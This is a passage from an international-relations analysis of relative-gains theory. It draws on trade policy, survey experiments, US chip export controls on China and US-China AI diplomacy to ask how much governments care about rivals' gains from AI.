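The case for restraint also depends on assumptions that Katzke and Futerman say they do not defend. If Fearon is right that deterrence would survive, states lose the main military reason to race and much of the reason for a preventive war, though they would still compete for ordinary economic gains. If a government wants hegemony, as Mearsheimer expects, it may prefer its own victory to mutual restraint. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may not take either the prize or the danger seriously.

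Katzke and Futerman also expect that rivals could detect a superintelligence project by its enormous data centres, but acknowledge that this may change if developers learn to train AI across many smaller sites. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. Researchers have measured how far public models trail one another, but not how much military or economic power a lead of a given size would bring.

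A leader might still lower its rivals' estimate of that power. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers diplomacy, rules requiring a country's AI systems to respect other states' sovereignty, hardware that prevents those systems from having certain capabilities, and limits on who inside the country may use the most powerful systems. Rivals would need to be able to check such measures, and the leader would have to be unable to reverse them. Otherwise B could promise restraint while its lead was small and abandon it once A could no longer respond.

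## Evidence from trade policy and surveys

The calculations so far have used unmeasured values of k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains. Trade is a natural place to look for better values because governments have spent decades deciding whether to accept deals that help their partners more than themselves, and researchers can ask citizens to make the same choice in surveys.

Good evidence of concern for relative gains would be a state or a citizen giving up a gain to keep someone else from gaining more. For example, state A might choose a deal that gives each side 9 over one that gives A 10 and B 14. Governments seldom face such a clear choice. More often they refuse or delay a deal, and a historian has to work out why. The table lists some reasons A might refuse 10 when B would get 14.

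| Why A refuses | What would make A accept |
|---|---|
| It fears what B could do with its lead | A smaller gain for B, even if A still gets 10 |
| It is holding out for better terms | A convincing final offer |
| One of its industries would lose, although the country would gain | Compensation for that industry |
| It expects B's companies to take its markets later | Protection for its future income |
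| It thinks the division is unfair | An equal split, or a good reason for an unequal one |

Neorealists expect a state to object to a partner's larger gains because the partner could use them to become more powerful and threaten it. But a government may make the same complaint for other reasons. A negotiator who wants better terms will say the partner is getting too much, and an industry that is losing customers to the partner's firms will describe its own loss as the nation's. This makes the evidence from the Tokyo Round trade codes hard to interpret.

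### American alarm about Japan

In 1990 Japan was a close American ally with an economy about half the size of America's, and its companies were taking markets from American ones. Michael Mastanduno (1991) studied how the American government responded in the aircraft, satellite and high-definition television industries. He found "clear signs of relative gains-seeking behavior" in American policymaking (quoted in Yeung and Quek, *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, 2022).

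The aircraft case is probably the most informative. In 1989 the American government reopened an agreement with Japan to jointly develop a fighter, the FSX, after critics warned that the project would help Japan build an aircraft industry to rival America's. The project went ahead once the United States had secured a guaranteed share of the production work and limits on the software it would hand over. Any government might have asked for the share of the work, since it increased America's own gain, but the limits on software reduced Japan's gain, which fits the neorealist account better.

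The United States pressed Japan to let foreign companies compete for the Japanese government's satellite orders. This would have helped American companies whether or not anyone in Washington worried about Japan's position. The US government also declined to fund a large national programme in high-definition television, although the programme's supporters gave similar warnings about Japan. So even if officials worried about relative gains in all three industries, that worry did not always decide what they did.

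Some Americans explicitly linked trade to power. Borrus and Zysman (1991), in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, argued that relative economic decline and failing technological leadership would soon undermine American power. Lobbying could also explain the trade disputes with Japan. Latham (1996), in *Market Opening or Corporate Welfare?*, a paper for the free-market Cato Institute, argued that they often arose because American firms had neglected the Japanese market and then asked their government for help. He thought American claims about cars and car parts rested on phony statistics.

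Both explanations can be true, since an industry will find it easier to get help if officials already fear that the country is falling behind. But neither shows that the United States feared for its safety. Japan relied on American forces for its defence, and Grieco expected k to be low between long-term allies that face a common enemy. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, objected that earlier studies had exaggerated the importance of relative gains by not separating policies meant to protect a country's security from those meant to protect its prosperity. The objection applies strongly to Japan, because a government that worries that Japanese chipmakers may put American ones out of business is thinking about America's future income.

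### Trade between rivals

If security is the motive, states should trade more freely with allies than with adversaries, because an ally's strength adds to their own safety. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield (1993) tested this using trade among major powers from 1905 to 1985. They found that free trade was more likely within military alliances than across them, and that alliances had a larger effect on trade when two great powers dominated the world than when there were several.

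The finding supports the neorealist view, and its second part agrees with Snidal's result that relative gains matter most when there are few rivals. It is weaker as evidence that governments gave anything up. Allies often have similar political systems and laws, which would help them trade even if nobody thought about security. Governments may also form alliances with countries they already trade with.

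Liberman studied two pairs of states that later went to war, Britain and Germany before the First World War and the United States and Japan before the Second. Neorealism should fit these cases well, because each pair had serious security disputes. But he concluded that relative economic gains were not very important in either. When there are several great powers, a state that stops trading with one rival may not make itself safer. The rival can trade with others and may later become an ally, and breaking off trade can make it more hostile.

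Britain may have made a mistake, or its belief in free trade may have been too strong for its strategists to overcome. Two cases cannot rule out either explanation. But a theory about what states do has to account for such mistakes if they are common, and wartime trade suggests that they may be. *Sleeping with the Enemy*, a statistical study of seven pairs of states since 1870, found that in most cases war had no significant effect on trade between the two sides, although trade sometimes fell temporarily.

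However, total trade can hardly change even when a government has thought carefully about its enemy's gains, because the government might ban the sale of only a few goods that strengthen the enemy's army. Case studies and statistics on particular goods would be a better test.

Liberman also predicted in 1996 that security fears about relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. He expected there to be several great powers, and thought trade between the countries most dangerous to one another was unlikely to benefit one side much more than the other. The United States and China have since become each other's main rivals while trading on an enormous scale. His prediction looks poor in their case, but his reasoning may still hold, because their rivalry has come to resemble the two-power case he contrasted with a world of several great powers.

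### What citizens choose when researchers change the deal

An experimenter can describe a deal to one group of people, change one detail for another group, and compare the answers. This comes close to rerunning the FSX negotiations with a smaller gain for Japan, which historians cannot do.

Rousseau (2002) found in *Motivations for choice* that how much people cared about relative gains depended on their beliefs, the opponent and the situation. Many people didn't consistently follow either school. Some aimed for fairness, and others sought relative gains when they stood to win something but absolute gains when they stood to lose.

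Rousseau asked students at four American universities, and separately the public in Virginia, about a trade agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and large gains to another country. Yeung and Quek report that people were more willing to support it if the other country was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan. If military hostility had mattered most, respondents should have preferred an agreement with Japan to one with Russia. They seem to have been thinking more about economic competition, as many people in Washington had been a decade earlier. But because the experiment varied the country and not the gains, it measured attitudes to each country rather than the effect of its gain.

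In an experiment by Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro (2001), which Yeung and Quek also describe, Americans each read one of twelve scenarios. The scenarios varied the division of gains, whether the trading partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Support for restricting trade was highest when the United States lost ground to a rich enemy, as Grieco would predict.

Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, surveyed a national sample of 2,350 Americans. Each read about a trade policy under which the United States gained jobs and its partner lost them, the United States lost jobs and its partner gained them, or both gained. Whether Americans gained jobs made a very large difference to support for the policy. Even when a single American would lose a job and 1,000 foreigners would gain jobs, only 22 percent supported it.

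On average, support did not depend on whether the partner country gained or lost. When the United States gained, support was 2.78 on a four-point scale in one condition and 2.74 in the other, a gap that could easily be chance. The average k in the sample therefore seems to be about zero, but only because two groups with opposite preferences cancelled each other out. People who scored low on social dominance, a measure of how much someone values hierarchy over equality, preferred the policy that helped both countries. High scorers preferred the policy that hurt the partner, as did the half of the sample who had said months earlier that trade helps one country's jobs at the expense of the other's.

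The United States gained equally in both conditions, so respondents could favor a partner's loss without giving up any American gains. They may not favor it when it would make Americans worse off.

The pattern varies by country. Mutz and Lee ran similar experiments in the United States and Canada for *How Much is One American Worth?* (2020). Americans again supported a policy about equally whether the partner gained or lost jobs, but Canadians preferred the policy that helped both, according to Political Science Now's summary. Mutz and Lee chose the two countries because their attitudes to competition differ. Canada also differs in that it is not competing to be the strongest state in the world.

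### Fairness can look like fear

A citizen who turns down an unequal deal may simply think it unfair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. *Fair Play?* (2020), an early draft of Brutger and Rathbun's study, notes that people in such experiments regularly give up money when they consider the division unequal. The other player is usually a stranger who cannot threaten them afterwards, so they have no strategic reason to refuse.

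*Fair Share?* (Brutger and Rathbun 2021) found that Americans apply a standard of fairness to trade, but not impartially. They mind an unequal result much more when the United States is behind than when the other country is. This makes fairness hard to distinguish from fear of relative gains, since both lead people to complain when the other side gets more.

When A is ahead, Grieco's formula adds value for every unit of A's lead over B. A fair-minded person in A's position would dislike being ahead, though less than being behind. Suppose this person subtracts 1 from a deal's value for every unit A is behind and 0.25 for every unit A is ahead. The table compares the value of four deals to this person with their value under Grieco's formula at k = 1.

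| A's gain | B's gain | Value under Grieco's formula | Value to a fair-minded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| 14 | 10 | 18 | 13 |
| 10 | −10 | 30 | 5 |
| 10 | −30 | 50 | 0 |

The last two rows, unlike the first, can separate the two motives, because someone who wants to get ahead should like the deal more when B loses more, while a fair-minded person should like it less.

Yeung and Quek's experiment includes both kinds of comparison. In August 2018, during the trade war, they surveyed 1,733 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online service that pays people for small tasks. Some considered removing import limits, which would help both Americans and foreigners. Others considered imposing limits, which would help Americans and hurt foreigners. About half of each group also learned that the foreigners' gain or loss would be significantly larger than the Americans' gain.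 Respondents rated the policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

| Policy | Extra information | Partner | Support without it | Support with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits | Partner gains more | China | 4.4 | 3.7 | −0.71 |
| Remove limits | Partner gains more | Unnamed country | 4.9 | 4.6 | −0.29 |
| Impose limits | Partner loses more | China | 3.4 | 2.8 | −0.57 |
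| Impose limits | Partner loses more | Unnamed country | 3.4 | 2.6 | −0.80 |

The first row comes close to testing whether people would give up a gain. Removing the limits would have made Americans better off, yet the share of respondents in favour fell by about 11 percentage points when they learned that the Chinese would gain more. Most respondents did not change sides, and average support stayed above the midpoint of 3.

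Relative gains seem to matter more when the partner is China than when it is unnamed, but the evidence is only suggestive. The two drops differ by 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.26, so a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The contrast was clearer among nationalists.

The last two rows are evidence against the idea that respondents simply wanted the United States to get ahead. When the partner lost more, the United States gained more in relative terms, so Grieco's formula predicts that support would rise. Support fell instead, even when the partner was China. Yeung and Quek sorted respondents' written explanations by motive and concluded that many did not want to harm foreigners, although respondents might also have expected a badly hurt China to retaliate. Yeung and Quek suggest that Mutz and Kim found no average effect because people's sympathy for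 a partner that loses may offset their approval of America's improved position.

This suggests that most citizens are, at most, defensive positionalists, in Grieco's phrase. They dislike falling behind but do not want to make a rival worse off.

### When a country is rising or falling

In the winter of 2020–21, Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger surveyed 4,394 people in China and the United States about a possible trade agreement (*Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, 2022 draft). Some read that their country's economy was declining relative to the partner's, and others read that it was rising.

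| Respondents | What they read | Change in support for the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | The United States is declining relative to an unnamed partner | −43% |
| Americans | The United States is declining relative to China | −86% |
| Chinese | China is declining relative to an unnamed partner | −18% |
| Chinese | China is rising relative to the United States | −28% |

The first and third rows are what neorealists would expect, and *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation* (2024), the published article, concludes that people in a rising power support cooperation more than people in a declining one. Fear of falling behind can't explain the last row, because these respondents had read that China was overtaking the United States, yet they still became less supportive of an agreement with it. Naming the rival evidently has a separate effect, perhaps because of resentment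 over the trade war or distrust of American promises. Part of the 86 percent among Americans probably has a similar cause.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people what they expected from the international order over the next ten years. Those who read that their country was declining expected it to lose, and this expectation partly explained why they opposed the agreement. Like the states in Powell's model, they seem to have cared about relative power because they thought it would affect what their country received later.

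These surveys asked about trade, not AI, and respondents lost nothing by choosing one answer over another. In a real dispute, people would notice higher prices or lost export orders and might become less willing to sacrifice a gain. Governments know more than citizens about a rival's military plans and may worry more about them. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what voters will tolerate than of how a defence ministry chooses.

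### The United States and China since the 1980s

American policy toward China provides a longer test of how a real government behaves. Both economies grew greatly, but China's grew much faster. The figures below are from the World Bank, rounded and in trillions of current dollars.

| Year | United States | China | Gap | China's output as a share of America's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 6.0 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 6% |
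| 2000 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 9.0 | 12% |
| 2010 | 15.0 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 40% |
| 2018 | 20.7 | 13.9 | 6.8 | 67% |

While China was far behind, the United States followed a policy of engagement. It expanded trade and supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Many people hoped that China's rise would not produce a major conflict. In 2018 the United States began a trade war with China, and the next administration, from the other party, kept the tariffs. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute, describes the two countries as competing in virtually every domain of global power.

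If growth alone softened rivalry, this period should have been calm, because American output roughly doubled after inflation between 1990 and 2018 and China's rose much more. But the argument about abundance requires shares to remain acceptable while the total grows, and in this period they changed a great deal. In the earlier formula that measures position by the ratio, the United States gains 0.69 from doubling its output and loses about 2.4 times k because its lead fell from more than 16 times China's output to 1.5 times. A government with a k above 0.29 would have preferred that neither country had grown.

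That comparison makes engagement look worse than it was. The United States could never have kept both economies from changing, and China would have grown somewhat without American trade. As Lieshout's objection to Grieco implies, only the part of China's growth that depended on the United States counts as a gain from cooperation, and that part is hard to estimate.

The timing nevertheless fits both a concern with relative position and Lieshout's proposal that k rises as states become closer in power. Around 1990 the United States was more worried about Japan, an ally with half its output, than about China, a communist state with 6 percent of it. American alarm about Japan faded when Japan's growth stalled, and alarm about China increased as China caught up.

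Several other explanations fit the same dates.

Nguyen and colleagues cite Autor, Dorn and Hanson, who found that competition from Chinese imports reduced employment and wages in the places exposed to it. Later studies found that these losses increased support for more extreme candidates and turned voters against incumbents. Many of the affected workers lived in states that decide presidential elections, so a president who cared nothing about China's power could have imposed tariffs to win those states. A similar explanation works for Japan, because a country whose economy is catching up with America's is usually also taking customers from American firms.

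Many Americans also believed that China was cheating. Bown and McCulloch (2009) compared American policy toward Japan and China, and describe measures based on the premise that both countries had gained an unfair advantage through subsidies, industrial policy or currency manipulation. Accusations that China breaks its promises became common in the trade war, and *How promise breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes* (Schweinberger, 2022) studied their influence on public support for trade between the United States and China. If broken promises are the main grievance, the problem is the one institutionalists describe, and better monitoring could help solve it.

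The tariffs may also have been a bargaining tool. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the declared aim in 2018 was to change the terms of trade with China so that the United States would benefit more than before. A government that wants more for itself need not care how much China gains. But if the tariffs were meant for bargaining, the United States should have lifted them once it had a deal, and most remained after the two governments signed an agreement in January 2020. China then bought less than it had promised, so the United States may have kept the tariffs partly as a punishment.

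Finally, China's conduct changed as its economy grew. It built a much stronger navy, pressed its claims in the South China Sea and became more authoritarian. The United States might have become more wary of such a government even if China's economy had stopped growing. Neorealists could answer that China acted this way because it had become stronger, but then American policy was responding to how China used its gains rather than to the gains themselves.

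American politicians often mixed these arguments. Yeung and Quek quote Joe Biden, who promised in 2020 to use tariffs "to win", and Marco Rubio, then a senator, who wrote that year that investing in China might earn better short-term returns but at a tremendous long-term cost. Rubio was asking Americans to give up a gain, which is the kind of evidence neorealists need. But the long-term cost he feared could have been lost industries, a stronger Chinese army or both.

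Tariffs on imports cannot settle whether states pursue relative gains, because they protect some American producers and may win votes. Limits on exports to a rival, such as controls on AI chips, are better evidence. A government that stops its own companies from selling an advanced product abroad gives up income and protects no domestic industry from foreign competition, so lobbying is a much less likely explanation.

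## How governments have treated the gains from AI so far

When the United States limits sales of AI chips to China, it turns away paying customers so that a rival will gain less. This is close to preferring an outcome in which each side gets 9 to one in which it gets 10 and its rival gets 14. Sullivan (2022) explained the Biden administration's reasoning in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but should now keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. A state that wants to stay two generations ahead can welcome its rival's progress if its own keeps pace. Sullivan's new aim sets no limit on the lead, so it is nearer to the ambition Mearsheimer saw in states than to Grieco's defensive caution. Sullivan valued computing both as a source of economic growth and as a driver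 of military modernisation.

### How the rules have changed

The first rules followed three weeks later. Successive administrations have since tightened and loosened them. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) and Becher's guide, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, describe these changes. A client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), covers the latest one.

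| Date | What the American government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China certain advanced chips |
| October 2023 and December 2024 | Tightened the controls |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world |
| April 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet the limits for China |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
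| July 2025 | Let H20 sales resume |
| December 2025 | Agreed to sales of the stronger H200, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the government |
| January 2026 | Began to review applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad |

The November rule closes a large gap. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, from which chips might reach China, though it exempts many American-owned buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale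 have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them.

In early December 2026 the H200 is still the best chip that China can buy with a licence, but hardly any are being sold. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the third quarter but no longer ships them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies may also have preferred to rent newer chips abroad while they could. If the Chinese government discouraged the orders, it too gave up a gain, better chips now, to depend less on a rival later.

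### What the controls cost

Three figures give some idea of the lost business.

| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $2.4 billion a quarter | Nvidia's licensed sales to China before they stopped | Deccan Chronicle |
| $12.6 billion | AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule | SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm |
| $70 billion | The opening for Nvidia's Chinese competitors | Robert Castellano, an investment writer |

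The second figure comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, and the third from Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*. None of these figures equals the American loss. Nvidia's licensed sales stopped even though the government still allowed them, some of the cancelled cloud business would have gone to companies in other countries, and Nvidia would not have won every sale in a free Chinese market.

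The true sacrifice could be much smaller, because AI chips are in short supply. If Nvidia can sell a chip to an American company for nearly the price a Chinese one would pay, the ban costs Nvidia little and helps the American buyer. American AI developers also compete with Chinese ones for customers, so they have a commercial reason to support the controls. Lobbying is a less likely explanation for the controls than for tariffs, but still possible.

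Grieco's formula shows how much each side's alternatives to a sale matter. Suppose a batch of chips would earn American firms 10 and be worth 40 to Chinese ones. The United States refuses to sell if k, its sensitivity to relative gains, is above 10/30, or 0.33. If China could replace 25 of the 40 with its own or smuggled chips, it gains only 15 from the sale, and the United States should refuse only if k is above 2. But if American buyers would pay almost as much, so that selling to China earns only 1 extra while China still gains 15, refusal makes sense at any k above 0.07. The controls therefore show that k is above zero, but not that it is large.

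### What they have done to China's AI

The controls should have their clearest effect on hardware. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 74 percent in May 2025, and reports that Chinese developers train almost all their models on American hardware. The 74 percent figure is rough, because it comes from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world total. America also invests far more in data centres, so it would probably have a large lead even without controls.

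SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China despite the controls. That is about a million chips if each uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) reports that a scandal at Nvidia led to Senate questions about smuggling and has revived the debate over whether the US government does enough to keep chips out of China.

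The controls' long-term effect on China's chip industry is disputed. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, thinks they have significantly slowed its growth. Castellano thinks they may help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Both could be right, since a ban on chipmaking machines holds those companies back while a ban on Nvidia's chips gives them a protected market. Bessent guessed that China's chips were "probably many years behind".

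The best open Chinese models are only months behind American ones, but this does not show that the controls have failed. In Sytsma's terms, the controls act mainly on the hardware gap, which comparisons of models do not capture. To measure the controls' effect on Chinese capability, a researcher would have to estimate how much computing power China would have bought without them and what it would have done with it.

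### Military use or relative position?

American officials justify the controls on national security grounds. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the latest rule, and the Commerce Department bureau that issues the rules described it as a way to keep sensitive technology from threatening American security while promoting the use of American technology around the world (BIS 2026). Different policies would follow from the wider purpose that Morrison Foerster describes, which is to stop Chinese companies from getting the computing power for frontier AI, whether for military or civilian uses.

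| | If the aim is to deny military uses | If the aim is to keep China behind |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not buy | The army and its suppliers | Any Chinese company |
| Which chips | Those above a fixed level of danger | The newest, whatever their level |
| Other goods | Free trade if they have no military use | Limits on anything that makes China much richer |
| A fee on sales | Does not make the chip any safer | Helps if Chinese buyers pay it |

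The chip export controls cover Chinese companies in general, but this is only weak evidence that they are meant to limit China's economy as well as its military. An official concerned only with the military would still want a broad ban, because the same chip can run a shopping assistant or help design a missile, and an exporter cannot see how it is used after the sale.

Earlier US export rules barred Nvidia's H100 from China, but in December 2025 the government approved the H200, which has the same processor with more memory. If the H100 was too dangerous for the Chinese army to have in 2023, the H200 should have been too dangerous in 2025. The difference was that American companies now had the better Blackwell chips. A limit that rises as American chips improve fits a policy of keeping China behind. Military danger can also be relative, though, since an army with better AI may have less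 to fear from its rival's chips.

Trade in other goods suggests that the concern is narrow. The United States and China have each proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from the other, mainly farm products and consumer goods. Bessent said that the United States does not want to separate the two economies and only needs to "de-risk". A government that minded every Chinese gain would scrutinize such a deal much more closely. Trade negotiators have long exchanged concessions of similar size, so the equal amounts don't necessarily reflect concern with balance.

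The 25 percent fee is hard to explain as military policy. It would reduce China's relative gain if Chinese buyers paid it. But if Nvidia pays the fee out of its profits, the money only moves from an American company to the American government.

Some of the reversals look like bargaining. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which many industries need. The American government approved H200 sales after a summit that October at which Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed chip sales. If the approval was part of a wider exchange, the United States gave up some of its lead for other benefits. A state with a finite k would accept such an exchange if the benefits were large enough, but a state that followed Grieco's stricter rule would always refuse it.

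The United States treats other buyers very differently from China. The European Union has agreed to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, and Nvidia and OpenAI are helping to build data centres in the United Arab Emirates. American policy is to spread the technology to almost everyone except China and a few other adversaries, whereas Davidson thought that a country could outgrow the world only if it stopped its technology from spreading. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a general restriction, and the government dropped it after protests from industry and allies. The evidence best fits a concern with one rival's position in one technology. That technology's military uses help explain why the concern doesn't extend to others, and Snidal's argument about central rivals helps explain why it applies to China and not to Japan.

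### Shares and levels in official plans

Governments also state goals for AI, some absolute and some relative. Every country can reach a goal such as more data centres at the same time, but one country can gain first place, or a certain share of the world total, only if another loses it.

| Statement | Aim | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Dominance in AI | Rank |
| American AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Rapid construction of data centres | Level |
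| China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Wider access to AI, especially for developing countries | Level |
| Blueprint by the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, November 2026 | 15 percent of world computing capacity by 2030 | Share |

America's 2025 AI Action Plan includes both absolute and relative goals. It calls for faster permits, research centres and a better electricity grid, which would make Americans richer whatever China did, but its title begins "Winning the Race". China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan presents AI as a public good for all countries. That position suits a country that is behind, because wider access reduces the leader's advantage. China's 2017 national AI plan, written for its own officials, set the relative goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

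The European target reported by EUbusiness shows how demanding a target can be when it is set as a share of the world total. Suppose Europe has 5 of the world's 100 units of computing power, and the total grows tenfold by 2030. Europe would then need 150 units to reach its target of 15 percent, which is 30 times what it has now. If it expanded only tenfold, to 50 units, its share would still be 5 percent. The target also conflicts with other countries' ambitions. If Europe had 15 percent and the United States kept its 74 percent, China and everyone else would have 11 percent between them.

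The White House paper takes its title from the Industrial Revolution, when the first countries to industrialise pulled far ahead of the rest, and examines whether AI could cause a second divergence. Most of its evidence is comparative. American companies received $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion for Chinese ones. The United States had built 154 of the world's 331 large AI systems. The paper uses "the decline of Europe" to mean the fall in the EU's share of world output from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025. Europe's economy grew considerably over those years, so the decline was only relative.

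Some of these comparisons overstate the American lead. The paper cites an estimate that the Chinese government spent $56 billion on AI in 2025, so the gap in total spending is smaller than the twelvefold lead in private investment suggests. It also cites a Microsoft finding that Israel, the last of the seven countries with a model in the top 200, was only 11 months behind the American frontier.

The paper's growth estimates do not imply a great divergence either. They range from about 1 percent of extra output to 45 percent, mostly over ten years. If AI added 7 percent to American output and nothing to anyone else's, the American share of the world economy would rise from 25 to 26 percent. An extra 45 percent would raise it to 33 percent. The paper also mentions a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI does all human work and output grows 45 percent a year. Ten years of that growth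 in the United States alone would raise its share to 93 percent. That would justify the paper's title, but the paper treats such AI as outside its scope.

Stated aims are weaker evidence than policy. Trump's line about the AI race, "America is going to win it", would suit a speech however much or little he cared about relative gains, and a diplomat gives up nothing by praising shared benefits.

### What the United States and China have agreed

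The United States and China have kept talking about AI while competing over it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe the early steps. AI first appeared on the agenda of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. Officials from both countries met in Geneva to discuss it in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

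In September 2026 Trump and Xi met for three days in Washington. They agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November, and improve crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

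The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect, and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. He thought the rivalry over AI would not affect this agreement because the agreement had "nothing to do with competition".

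This is more convincing for some weapons than for others. Neither government wants its own AI to start a nuclear war by mistake, so each has reason to keep people in control even if the other does not. But if autonomous drones react faster than drones with human operators, each side is tempted to remove the operators, and the agreement becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would then depend on each side detecting violations, which is difficult when a supervised drone and an autonomous one may differ by a few lines of software. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The agreement also leaves room for argument about which operations are major.

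The incident channel is a more modest step but easier to sustain. If an AI system made by a company in one country attacks computers in the other, both governments benefit from learning quickly that it was an accident, and sharing that information gives neither side better chips or models.

### Safety work that gives a rival little

Bucknall and colleagues studied why some kinds of cooperation on AI safety are riskier than others. A leading state may worry that joint research will advance AI in general, help its rival catch up, or expose national secrets. It may also fear sabotage, such as through a hidden weakness in shared software.

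Safety research can help a rival because some methods also make AI more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models better behaved and more capable. Suppose a joint project on such a method is worth 5 to each side in avoided accidents, and also adds 2 to the leader's capabilities and 8 to the follower's, because the leader already knew most of it. The leader gains 7 in total and the follower 13, so the leader refuses if its k is above 7/6, or about 1.2. If the project only prevented accidents, each side would gain 5 and the leader would accept at any k.

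Bucknall and colleagues then compared four areas of work.

| Area | What a rival might get out of it | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems or data centres | Details of hardware and security, or a hidden way to fake compliance | Better |
| Protocols: shared standards and good practice | Standards that suit its own companies | Better |
| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Tools that can also build stronger models | Worse |
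| Evaluations: tests of what AI systems can do | Sensitive knowledge, for instance about weapons | Worse |

Verification scores well because it is meant to confirm what a state has already claimed. A device that proves how much computing power a company used in training does not make anyone's model better. States can also limit what inspectors see. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let its members fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Protocols score well because they mostly record what both sides already know. One example is an agreed definition of an AI incident, which the new channel between Washington and Beijing will need.

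A state that leads in a technology sometimes benefits from sharing it. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. An accidental Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States gained from safer Soviet weapons. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A method that stops AI systems copying themselves without permission might meet the same two conditions.

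Researchers cooperate more than their governments do. Since 2017, foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers have come from China more often than from any other country, although most of these papers have no foreign co-authors. Governments may tolerate this collaboration because the results are public anyway, or because they have not looked at it closely.

### Is AI a race or a stag hunt?

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that "race" is the wrong word for AI. In their account, a race is over something that only one side can enjoy and that neither can keep from the other. AI is nearly the reverse, because one person's use of a model hardly prevents another's, and a company can shut foreigners out of its model, as OpenAI did with Chinese users, though anyone can run DeepSeek's.

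Babic and Wong compare AI to the stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they work together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best by hunting whatever the others hunt. For the United States and China, the stag is partly the prevention of disastrous mistakes and partly the profit from developing AI for the public. Babic and Wong add that chip sales bring Americans cheaper electronics and give the United States leverage over countries that depend on its technology.

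A neorealist would reply that states compete over more than the use of models. Two countries can run the same model, but only one can use a given chip or have the stronger army. Critics of the H200 approval worry about what China could do with the chips, and cheaper electronics would not remove that worry. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, accused Trump of "selling out" national security.

The stag hunt is a trust dilemma like Katzke and Futerman's, so enough concern with relative gains turns it into a prisoner's dilemma. If the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a rabbit is worth 2, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing, this happens when k is above 1. A hunter then prefers the rabbit even if the other is certain to wait for the stag, because it leaves the first hunter ahead.

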